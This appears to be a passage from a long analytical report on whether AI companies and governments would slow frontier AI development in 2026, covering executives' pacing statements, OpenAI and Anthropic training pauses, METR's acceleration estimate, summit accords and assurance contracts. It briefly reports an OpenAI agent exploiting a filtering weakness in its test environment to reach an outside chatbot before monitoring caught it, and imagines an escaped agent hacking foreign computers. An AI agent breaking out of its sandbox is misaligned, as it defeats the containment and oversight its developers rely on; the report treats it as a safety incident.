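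Other events also made company leaders more likely to speak. The July letter had shown them that many of their own researchers wanted a way to slow down, and Amodei's essay linked to it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic only days before the essay appeared. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, presented the statements against that background, although Berkowitz noted that the essay was not necessarily a response to Coxon.

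Congressional elections were about seven weeks away. Some legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, company leaders were addressing Congress as well as their rivals. A leader who expects a law to slow everyone down can call for restraint without trusting rival companies.

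### Doubts about the speakers' motives

David Sacks made the most direct challenge in a post late that Saturday night, daring the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop." ABC News reported Altman as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That position only partly answered the dare, because a company can do a great deal of safety work without slowing down.

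Sacks dared each company to do alone what Amodei had proposed they do together, so refusing would not prove bad faith. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

Others also made the charge of regulatory capture. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. On the same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. A company that already runs such tests would find the law easier to meet than a smaller competitor would.

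Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was real but came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share offering. By that standard, OpenAI had given stronger evidence of concern when it postponed its own offering, though Karpf trusted Altman less than Amodei. Altman announced the postponement in an interview the day before Amodei's essay came out, so it was not a response to the essay.

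Support for rules that would burden Anthropic is better evidence against the charge. In his second essay, in November, Amodei wrote that a company that obeys a new AI law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and added that liability alone could not ensure safety.

Karpf objected mainly that the industry should not set its own pace, whatever its leaders' motives. He argued that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed deliberate pacing but said a handful of companies should not control it.

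Leaving the pace to the government was difficult because the president did not want to slow down. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump said in late September the United States would not be "putting on brakes." Karpf cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could enforce existing rules more aggressively. That would not require a new law, but it would still require officials willing to act. Karpf's argument is therefore stronger against letting companies set the pace permanently than against a company slowing down while the government does nothing.

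### How much delay a lead over China can buy

Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei allowed for this in his essay by saying that any slowdown among democracies should last no longer than their lead.

If American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies progress at the speed the Americans had before slowing down, the Americans can delay their progress by at most six months in total before losing the lead, however they spread out the delay. The lead would last 12 months if they slowed to half their former speed, and 30 months if they slowed to 80%. In both cases, American progress would end up six months behind where it would have been.

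Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. To get it without giving up first place, American companies would need a lead that long, Chinese restraint, or a way to slow China down. This helps explain why he wanted restrictions on chip sales as well as cooperation, even though the restrictions made cooperation harder to get.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI began slowing some of its work before any of the September statements. On August 7, it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety rules required.

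On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It cited the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research as its reasons. All three would apply even if the company expected every rival to keep racing.

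The next pause began on September 20, eight days after Altman endorsed pacing. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to search for information found a weakness in the filtering of its test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools.

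OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Neither the stated cause of the pause nor the condition for resuming concerned rivals. OpenAI also didn't announce the pause until September 25, five days after it began. If it had paused to reassure competitors, it would have had a reason to tell them at once.

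Expectations about rivals could still have had a small influence. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, yet it stopped a wide range of work. Perhaps its managers were more willing to stop than before because they thought Anthropic and Google would not take advantage. But OpenAI had also tightened its rules in August, which would have had the same effect. The pause would probably have lasted longer if the company had been waiting for others to join it.

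### The finding that Anthropic had sped up

On November 5, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) pointed out that METR's researchers were studying the company when Amodei called for a slower pace.

From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarized the results.

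| Comparison with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR based its overall judgment of "around twice" partly on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgment. It applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the speedup. Its best guess was that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of it.

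This finding does not show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's essay. He published it late in the year that METR measured, and the acceleration was one of his reasons for writing. Suppose Anthropic worked at twice its old rate until September 12 and then halved its speed for the remaining seven weeks. Its average for the year would have been 1.87 times the old rate, which METR's data could not distinguish from the 2 times it would have averaged without slowing at all.

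Rivals had more reason to worry about how little they could check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution for a company that fears a faster race, but a company protecting its lead would do the same.

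Anthropic did not comment immediately. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that McCandlish accepted that the missing evidence made METR's work harder to check.

Brinsa also described a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a total above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public wording was accurate as an estimate, but a rival who relied on it could easily have underestimated Anthropic's speed.

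In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had a reason to be more careful, whatever its competitors did.

Companies kept releasing new models that fall. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. These releases are weak evidence about whether companies had started to slow down, since much of the work on a new model happens well before its release. But they can make slowing down harder, because each one gives competitors something to catch up with.

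### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. Amodei stressed that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

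Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the company finished such a model every 90 days, this research would be without the newest model about 16% of the time. Older models could still help, so the research would slow by less than that. Amodei called the wait a small first step toward a speed limit.

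Anthropic's delay is more likely than any other act that followed the September statements to have depended on what the company expected of its rivals. Its rivals had endorsed pacing two and a half months earlier, and OpenAI had twice shown it was willing to interrupt its own work. But a short delay doesn't require much trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader with a small lead needed only a 17% chance that its rival would pace, because the leader could start racing again at once. Anthropic can likewise end its delay if a competitor pulls ahead.

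Amodei's November essay suggests another motive. In it, he described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top," in which the company adopts a responsible practice and competitors then copy it. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know that they chose Anthropic because of such practices, and says those companies almost always become more interested. On this view, Anthropic slows down first to change what its rivals do, and need not already expect them to slow down.

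Mowshowitz doubted that this strategy reduces the danger overall. In his view, Anthropic pushes others both to race toward superintelligence and to be responsible. He also worried that a candidate may praise Anthropic's safety practices because she wants to fit in there, and that the company she turned down may then overestimate how much researchers care about those practices. Kuran described this kind of false public preference, though here it would make support for caution look larger than it is.

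On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared limits on how capable AI may become. Lotz reported no matching delay from OpenAI.

### Telling trust in rivals from a company's own reasons

A pause after an incident tells rivals little about trust, because a company would probably stop to repair its safeguards whether or not it expected others to slow. A delay without an incident can tell them more. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that Anthropic now expects others to pace. Suppose also that a company with that expectation would delay a run 40% of the time, and one that expected a race would do so 10% of the time. After a delay, the probability rises to

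$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 63\%$$

If a company that expected a race would still delay 25% of the time for other reasons, such as pleasing regulators, the probability would rise only to about 41%. Outsiders cannot choose between these figures without knowing more about how Anthropic made its decision.

| Evidence | If expectations about rivals mattered | If the company acted for its own reasons |
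|---|---|---|
| Training schedules written before and after September 12 | Dates change after rivals' statements or pauses | Dates change after incidents or test results |
| Conditions for resuming work | The company watches what rivals are doing | The company finishes its own safeguards |
| Statements to investors | It warns that it may speed up if others do | It presents the delay as a cost of safety |
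| Managers' forecasts of rivals' speed | Forecasts fall before the company slows | Forecasts stay the same |

Internal schedules would be the most useful, because they would show what a company planned to do before its leaders spoke publicly. Statements to investors are easier to obtain. A publicly traded company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about important risks, so its managers have a reason to be more careful in those statements than in an essay or a post on X.

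Forecasts would be the most direct way to test the effect of public statements, but someone has to collect them in advance. An independent group could confidentially ask managers at each company every month how likely each rival was to start a larger training run in the next three months. If those estimates had fallen in mid-September and schedules had then slipped, the statements would be a plausible cause. If schedules had slipped while the estimates stayed the same, the companies would probably have been responding to their own incidents, regulators or staff.

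Anthropic's next decision could provide some evidence even without such a survey. If a rival begins a much larger run in December and Anthropic then cuts its delay short, Anthropic's restraint probably depended on what it expected the rival to do. If Anthropic instead waits until its safety work is finished, it probably had other reasons for the delay.

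## Summit declarations and government accords

Over nine hours on September 12, 2026, four company leaders each endorsed a slower pace in different words. Governments usually announce a shared position by negotiating one text, signing it together and publishing the list of signers.

A joint declaration removes some of the doubts that separate statements leave. Each signer knows which sentences the others accepted. Nobody has to speak first and wait for a reply, whereas the developers in Rubinstein's game fail to coordinate because they depend on replies. Everyone can also see which governments and companies did not sign.

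A government's refusal to sign a declaration can be more informative than a signature. Suppose half of all governments would restrain their AI developers if others did the same. Signing a general declaration commits a government to little, so suppose 90% of these willing governments would sign one, and 60% of the unwilling ones would too. A signature then raises the probability that a government is willing from 50% to only 60%, while a refusal lowers it to 20%.

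When governments sign a single text, it can go no further than the most reluctant of them will allow. Organizers of open letters face the same problem, but a government can insist on removing a sentence it dislikes, while an employee can only decline to sign.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments held the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The summit's declaration had 28 signatories and focused on safety and fair access, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. It set no limit on the speed of AI development. By signing it, the United States and China both acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm," and from then on each could cite the other's signature.

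In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish, before the next summit, a framework stating at what point the risks from its models would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point.

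This promise to pause under certain conditions went further toward limiting the pace of AI development than anything governments signed at these summits. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the promise applied regardless of what rivals did. A company that doubted its rivals would pause therefore had a reason to set its thresholds high enough that it would never have to pause either.

Governments split publicly at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Its refusal was therefore poor evidence that it preferred to race, and a rival who applied the 20% figure from the example above to Britain would have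 been badly wrong.

What governments could agree on had changed by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. MeriTalk quotes the declaration as stressing "industry-led voluntary measures" along with security and technical solutions, and notes that this matched the Trump administration's position. Common Dreams reported that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said at the summit, "we totally reject global governance of AI." Companies could now be fairly sure that no worldwide limit was coming soon, and that their competitors knew this too. Any restraint in the near future would have to depend on what they expected of each other.

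The tone had changed little by early September. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 document dated ten days before Amodei's essay, opens with AI's promise for industry, productivity and growth.

### How well companies kept their earlier promises

A company deciding whether to trust a new joint promise can look at whether signatories kept earlier ones. In December 2025, METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published the kind of framework they promised. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

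Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. All scored poorly, from 8% to 35%. The researchers' standards were stricter than what the companies had promised, so a low score does not by itself show that a company broke its promise.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the American government that they would agree to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts," as O'Brien and Miller reported. They also promised to report flaws publicly and develop watermarks for AI-generated images. Nine more companies signed up later.

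Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

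A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. The study is therefore a good guide to what rivals could see, but an imperfect one to how companies behaved. Visibility matters more for building trust, because a promise doesn't reassure rivals unless they can see that it was kept.

Twelve out of 20 is 60%, which is below the two-thirds confidence that a developer needs in the original payoff table, and publishing a document is far easier than slowing down. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all published frameworks, so each had more reason to trust its closest American rivals than to trust the Chinese companies on the list. The promise to publish also had a date and a visible product. Companies gave outsiders the least evidence about their promises on secret security, which had neither.

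Neither assessment tested the promise to stop. The closest thing to a test came in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its own safety rules required better safeguards. This is some evidence that a written threshold can bind a company, at least for a while and at least when its own models have recently caused alarm.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, seventeen days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signers as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

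The signers agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
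| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. None of the reported terms sets a deadline or limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding," but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) added that companies appeared free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore fail its audit without its rivals learning of it, or pass without getting credit.

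Signing required little of the companies. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) pointed out that they had already adopted several of the recommended practices. A signature is weak evidence that a company has changed its plans if it was already doing much of what it promised.

The list of signers was nonetheless more complete than the one two weeks earlier. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both declined to call for a slower pace, signed the accord, and its wording helps to explain why. Deutscher quotes the signers' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Zuckerberg had argued something close to this against Amodei, whose proposals assumed that how fast one company could safely move depended on how fast the others moved.

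The signing made it common knowledge that all six leaders had publicly accepted outside audits and that Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, was willing to sign a text that did not mention a slowdown. According to Duball, he also told reporters that everyone needed to work together to "win safely." A rival who had taken his September essay as a sign that Anthropic would slow down might reasonably have become less confident of that.

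People also interpreted the same accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Duball quotes Zuckerberg as calling it a start too. But in November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits, and nothing Zuckerberg had said suggested he wanted one.

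The accord could still help with pacing later. If the companies ever agreed to limit their speed, outside auditors who already knew a company's systems could check its compliance. Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The regular meetings may be worth more than the text, since Blume and Ortmann's groups had to talk repeatedly to get the full benefit of talking. But antitrust law would have to let the six companies discuss more than technical standards.

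### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in the week before the accord. Afterward, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with talks due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but some analysts thought the working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating.

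The U.S. and Chinese governments issued separate texts with different wording, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents," while the Chinese State Council used "AI" in both places. Trump tends to use his new term for all AI, so the two sides probably meant the same thing. But an official in Beijing cannot tell from the published texts whether an accident with an ordinary model counts as an "SI incident." If the governments had signed a single text, Chinese and American officials would have had to define the term together beforehand.

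Such a channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped and began breaking into Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

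Coordination depends most on what happens after an alert. Morris and Shin showed that one message can be enough for two sides to act together if both have agreed in advance what the receiver will do. Without such a plan, Washington could report that a model had escaped without knowing whether Beijing would stop similar experiments, continue them, or rush to catch up with the work that had produced such a capable model.

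Each government also has reasons to misuse the channel. It may not report an accident, because doing so would reveal a weakness and perhaps how advanced its systems are. It may also exaggerate a danger in the hope that the other side will slow down. Inspectors could limit both problems, but neither government has announced any.

The channel does not commit either side to a slower pace, and no Chinese government statement seems to have offered to slow development if the United States did. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control. Xi's statement shows some concern about the danger, but a government can insist on human control and still want its companies to move as fast as possible, as many American officials do.

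In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials on both sides were still discussing making AI cooperation one of the results of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. The headline described the two countries as racing to shape the agenda, so they may also have been competing over the terms of that cooperation.

### Texts from the other governments

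Governments without a leading developer have less to lose from a slower race, and some have been more direct. Four days after Amodei's essay, the president of the European Commission also called for pacing, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

On September 21, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They cited warnings that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

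Such an institution could give governments the public event they need to coordinate. If every government knew that crossing a certain threshold would bring them all into talks, none would have to guess whether the others had noticed. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) observed that the United States and China had not joined the call. Those two countries produce most of the models likely to be the first to cross a threshold.

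A broader group met in Paris on November 9 and signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. This declaration is separate from the Paris statement of 2025. This time the United Kingdom signed, along with France, Japan, Canada and five other countries. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

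The companies committed to having ways to shut down models they control, even during training, and the text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. This commitment to be able to stop is weaker than the Seoul promise to stop once risks pass a threshold. But the signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, rivals will be able to compare companies' results, which the White House accord does not guarantee.

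| 2026 text | US government | Chinese government | Leading American developers | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September 21 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not asked to sign | Signers cite warnings about it but set no limit |
| US–China channel, September 25–26 | Agreed | Agreed | Not parties | No commitment |
| White House accord, September 29 | Signed | Not a party | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | No commitment |
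| Paris Declaration, November 9 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Anthropic and OpenAI | Signers must be able to pause, but set no limit |

The two governments that matter most agreed only to the channel, the narrowest of the four. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Declaration, so each knows that the other has publicly accepted more than Google, Meta and xAI have. That could help if the two wanted to start pacing first, but it does little for a company that needs to be confident about all its rivals.

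### When governments announce a race

Officials' promises to win the AI race are also public signals. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." In July 2025, the Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI industry "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits.

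The White House publicized supporters' praise for its AI plan in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). One supporter wrote that the plan put the country in a position "to win the AI race."

Statements like these can turn a hopeful rival into a racer. Suppose Chinese officials are 70% confident that the United States would hold back if China did, which is just enough for them to hold back in the original payoff table. Suppose an American government determined to race would talk publicly about winning 90% of the time. One that was willing to hold back might also do so half the time, because voters like to hear it. After hearing such talk, the Chinese officials' confidence falls to

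$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 56\%$$

and they race. In a stag hunt, the announcement of a race can therefore help to cause one.

A country that intends to race gains if its rival holds back, so it would do better to keep its intention quiet. American officials stated theirs publicly, most likely because they were speaking mainly to other audiences, such as voters, investors, members of Congress and allied governments deciding whose technology to buy. Chinese officials heard the statements too, and they have little reason to suspect a trick, since a country that secretly planned to hold back would gain nothing by convincing them that it was racing.

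The officials have serious reasons for what they say. Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and that established companies often favor rules that keep out competitors. If Bessent is right that China would not pause, racing is America's best reply in the original table too. And if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was never possible, so talk of winning has not harmed it.

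In a 2017 national plan, China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. American officials who expect China to race can cite that plan, and Chinese officials can cite *Winning the Race*. The evidence that each side intends to race is public, official and easy to quote, while evidence that either is willing to slow down is scattered through remarks about safety and human control.

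A government that uses race language may still care about danger. The Action Plan also called for research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them. A government can want to win and still prefer a slower race, but rivals need to see that preference in the public record.

Race language is also hard to take back. A president who has promised to win may lose support at home if he slows down, and companies that have built their plans on his promise will lobby against a change. In late September, Trump agreed to a dialogue with Xi on AI risks and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." He may have given Xi a warmer account of his intentions in private. If so, that could reassure Xi, but developers and officials in both countries who had heard only the public remark would go on planning for a race.

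## Conditional pledges and the checks that make them believable

A developer that slows down while its rival races gets 0, the worst result in the original payoff table. An open letter or a general declaration does not prevent this. A conditional pledge can, because a developer promises to slow down only if enough others make the same promise.

### How an assurance contract works

An assurance contract binds nobody until enough people have signed, and then binds everyone who signed. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. A backer promises $50 toward a new product, and the site charges her card only if the promises reach a target, so she loses almost nothing by signing up first.

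Suppose developers A and B can each sign a contract to pace that takes effect only if both sign. If either doesn't sign, both will race.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **A does not sign** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If *q* is the probability that B signs, signing is worth $4q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 2q$ to A, and not signing is worth 2. A therefore loses nothing by signing, however unlikely B is to join. Without the contract, A would pace only if it was at least two-thirds confident that B would too. The contract also removes the outcome in which one developer races while the other paces, so it would work equally well if that outcome were worth 5 to the racer, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

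The contract can still fail. If A is certain that B won't sign, A gains nothing by signing, so even a small drawback will deter it. If legal fees and annoyed investors reduce A's payoff by 0.2, A will sign only if it thinks the chance that B will sign is above 10%. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract. If the contract fails, the organizer pays those who signed. With a payment of 0.3, A would get 2.1 by signing alone and 2 by staying out, so it would sign whatever it expected B to do. A foundation or a government could offer the payment, and would owe nothing if everyone signed.

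With more developers, the organizer has to decide how many signatures to require. If five developers are each 90% likely to sign, and decide independently, all five will sign 59% of the time and at least four will sign 92% of the time. But a contract that needs only four signatures lets the fifth developer race while the others hold back. If developers gain more by racing against pacers than by joining them, each will hope to be the fifth, and too few may sign. Requiring all five signatures removes this temptation but lets any one of them block the contract.

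These results assume that somebody can enforce the contract. If nobody can, two developers that have signed still face the payoffs in the original table, and each will pace only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will keep its word. The signatures give them a shared text and a starting date, but are weaker evidence of what either will do, because a developer that plans to race also has a reason to sign.

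### A pledge for company staff

In May 2026, the LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed an assurance contract for researchers. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading company signed too. The post leaves both numbers open. Walking away could mean taking leave, walking out, or coming to work but doing only safety research. The author took the idea partly from biologists who agreed to stop work they had pioneered on "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

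A website would verify where each signer worked. Until the pledge took effect, it would keep the signers' names secret and publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies. This would help the cautious employees in Granovetter's model, who speak only after others have spoken. They could watch the count rise and add to it without anyone knowing.

But the condition is very strict. The post suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Pacing the Frontier* asked much less of its signers, and still nobody from xAI signed it, so a pledge on these terms would have failed no matter how many people signed at the other companies. The author asks whether to leave out the Chinese companies, whose staff might face government scrutiny as well as job loss. That would make the condition easier to meet, but Americans who fear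 Chinese competition would then have less reason to sign.

When signing a pledge carries little risk, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer would do. Suppose a researcher would lose 10 units by walking out, counting her salary and perhaps her visa, and she sees a 2% chance that the pledge will take effect. Her expected loss is 0.2 units, so she might sign to make a point even if she would never walk out. As the count approached *N*, the expected loss would rise, and some signers would look for a way to withdraw. The author argues that a large count would be a stronger statement than an open letter even if the walkout never happened, but this is true only if the signers think the walkout could happen.

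One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would cause little delay. The commenter also estimated that the less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers but agreed that this might be changing. METR later found that AI's help probably explained most of Anthropic's acceleration, which strengthens the commenter's first point.

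### Whether a handful of leaders could simply agree

Company leaders have come close to making a conditional pledge. In January, Hassabis expressed hypothetical support for a pause if all his rivals joined. In July, Axios quoted Altman as telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. Altman tied this to society's readiness and did not mention what rivals would do.

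OpenAI's 2018 charter made a conditional pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival fitted that description, so no rival could rely on the pledge.

In April 2026, Katja Grace questioned the common belief that coordination is extremely hard. She asked what would stop Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk while racing to build it, from meeting, deciding to pause together and working out how to police the pause. They would need China's leader too, but she saw no obvious reason to think he would refuse to talk or had nothing to gain from a deal. The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one was on a world champion team at the negotiation game Diplomacy. She thought they were not trying as hard as they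 could.

Some readers replied that the leaders have less power than she assumed. One distinguished power a person owns from power others lend him. On this account, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold borrowed power, which investors, boards and staff might withdraw if the three men stopped making progress. Musk owns more of what he controls but still depends on investors who expect growth. Another reader wrote that companies are partly autonomous and that chief executives control them less than they like to suggest.

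Others doubted that the leaders wanted an agreement. Companies may have selected them for their dedication to progress, and people in competitions tend to overestimate their chances of winning, as governments have done before wars. A reader who supported Grace's question thought a pause would become possible only when the leaders became frightened of what they were building.

The events of September support part of Grace's argument. Four company leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, so the small number of people involved did make it easy to agree in public. But by early December they had still not agreed on a speed, a date or a method of checking. The replies about borrowed power also suggest a use for an assurance contract. A chief executive who asks her investors to accept a slowdown only if every major rival slows too is asking for much less than one who proposes to go first.

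### Agreements between competitors and antitrust law

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, set out a plan for conditional pauses. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions in place.

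Under such a scheme, OpenAI's pause in September 2026 could have set off pauses elsewhere. But OpenAI did not announce it for five days, and no rival had promised to respond. The scheme also gives a developer a reason to avoid finding a danger, because a failed test stops its own work. That reason would be stronger if the developer had to stop alone.

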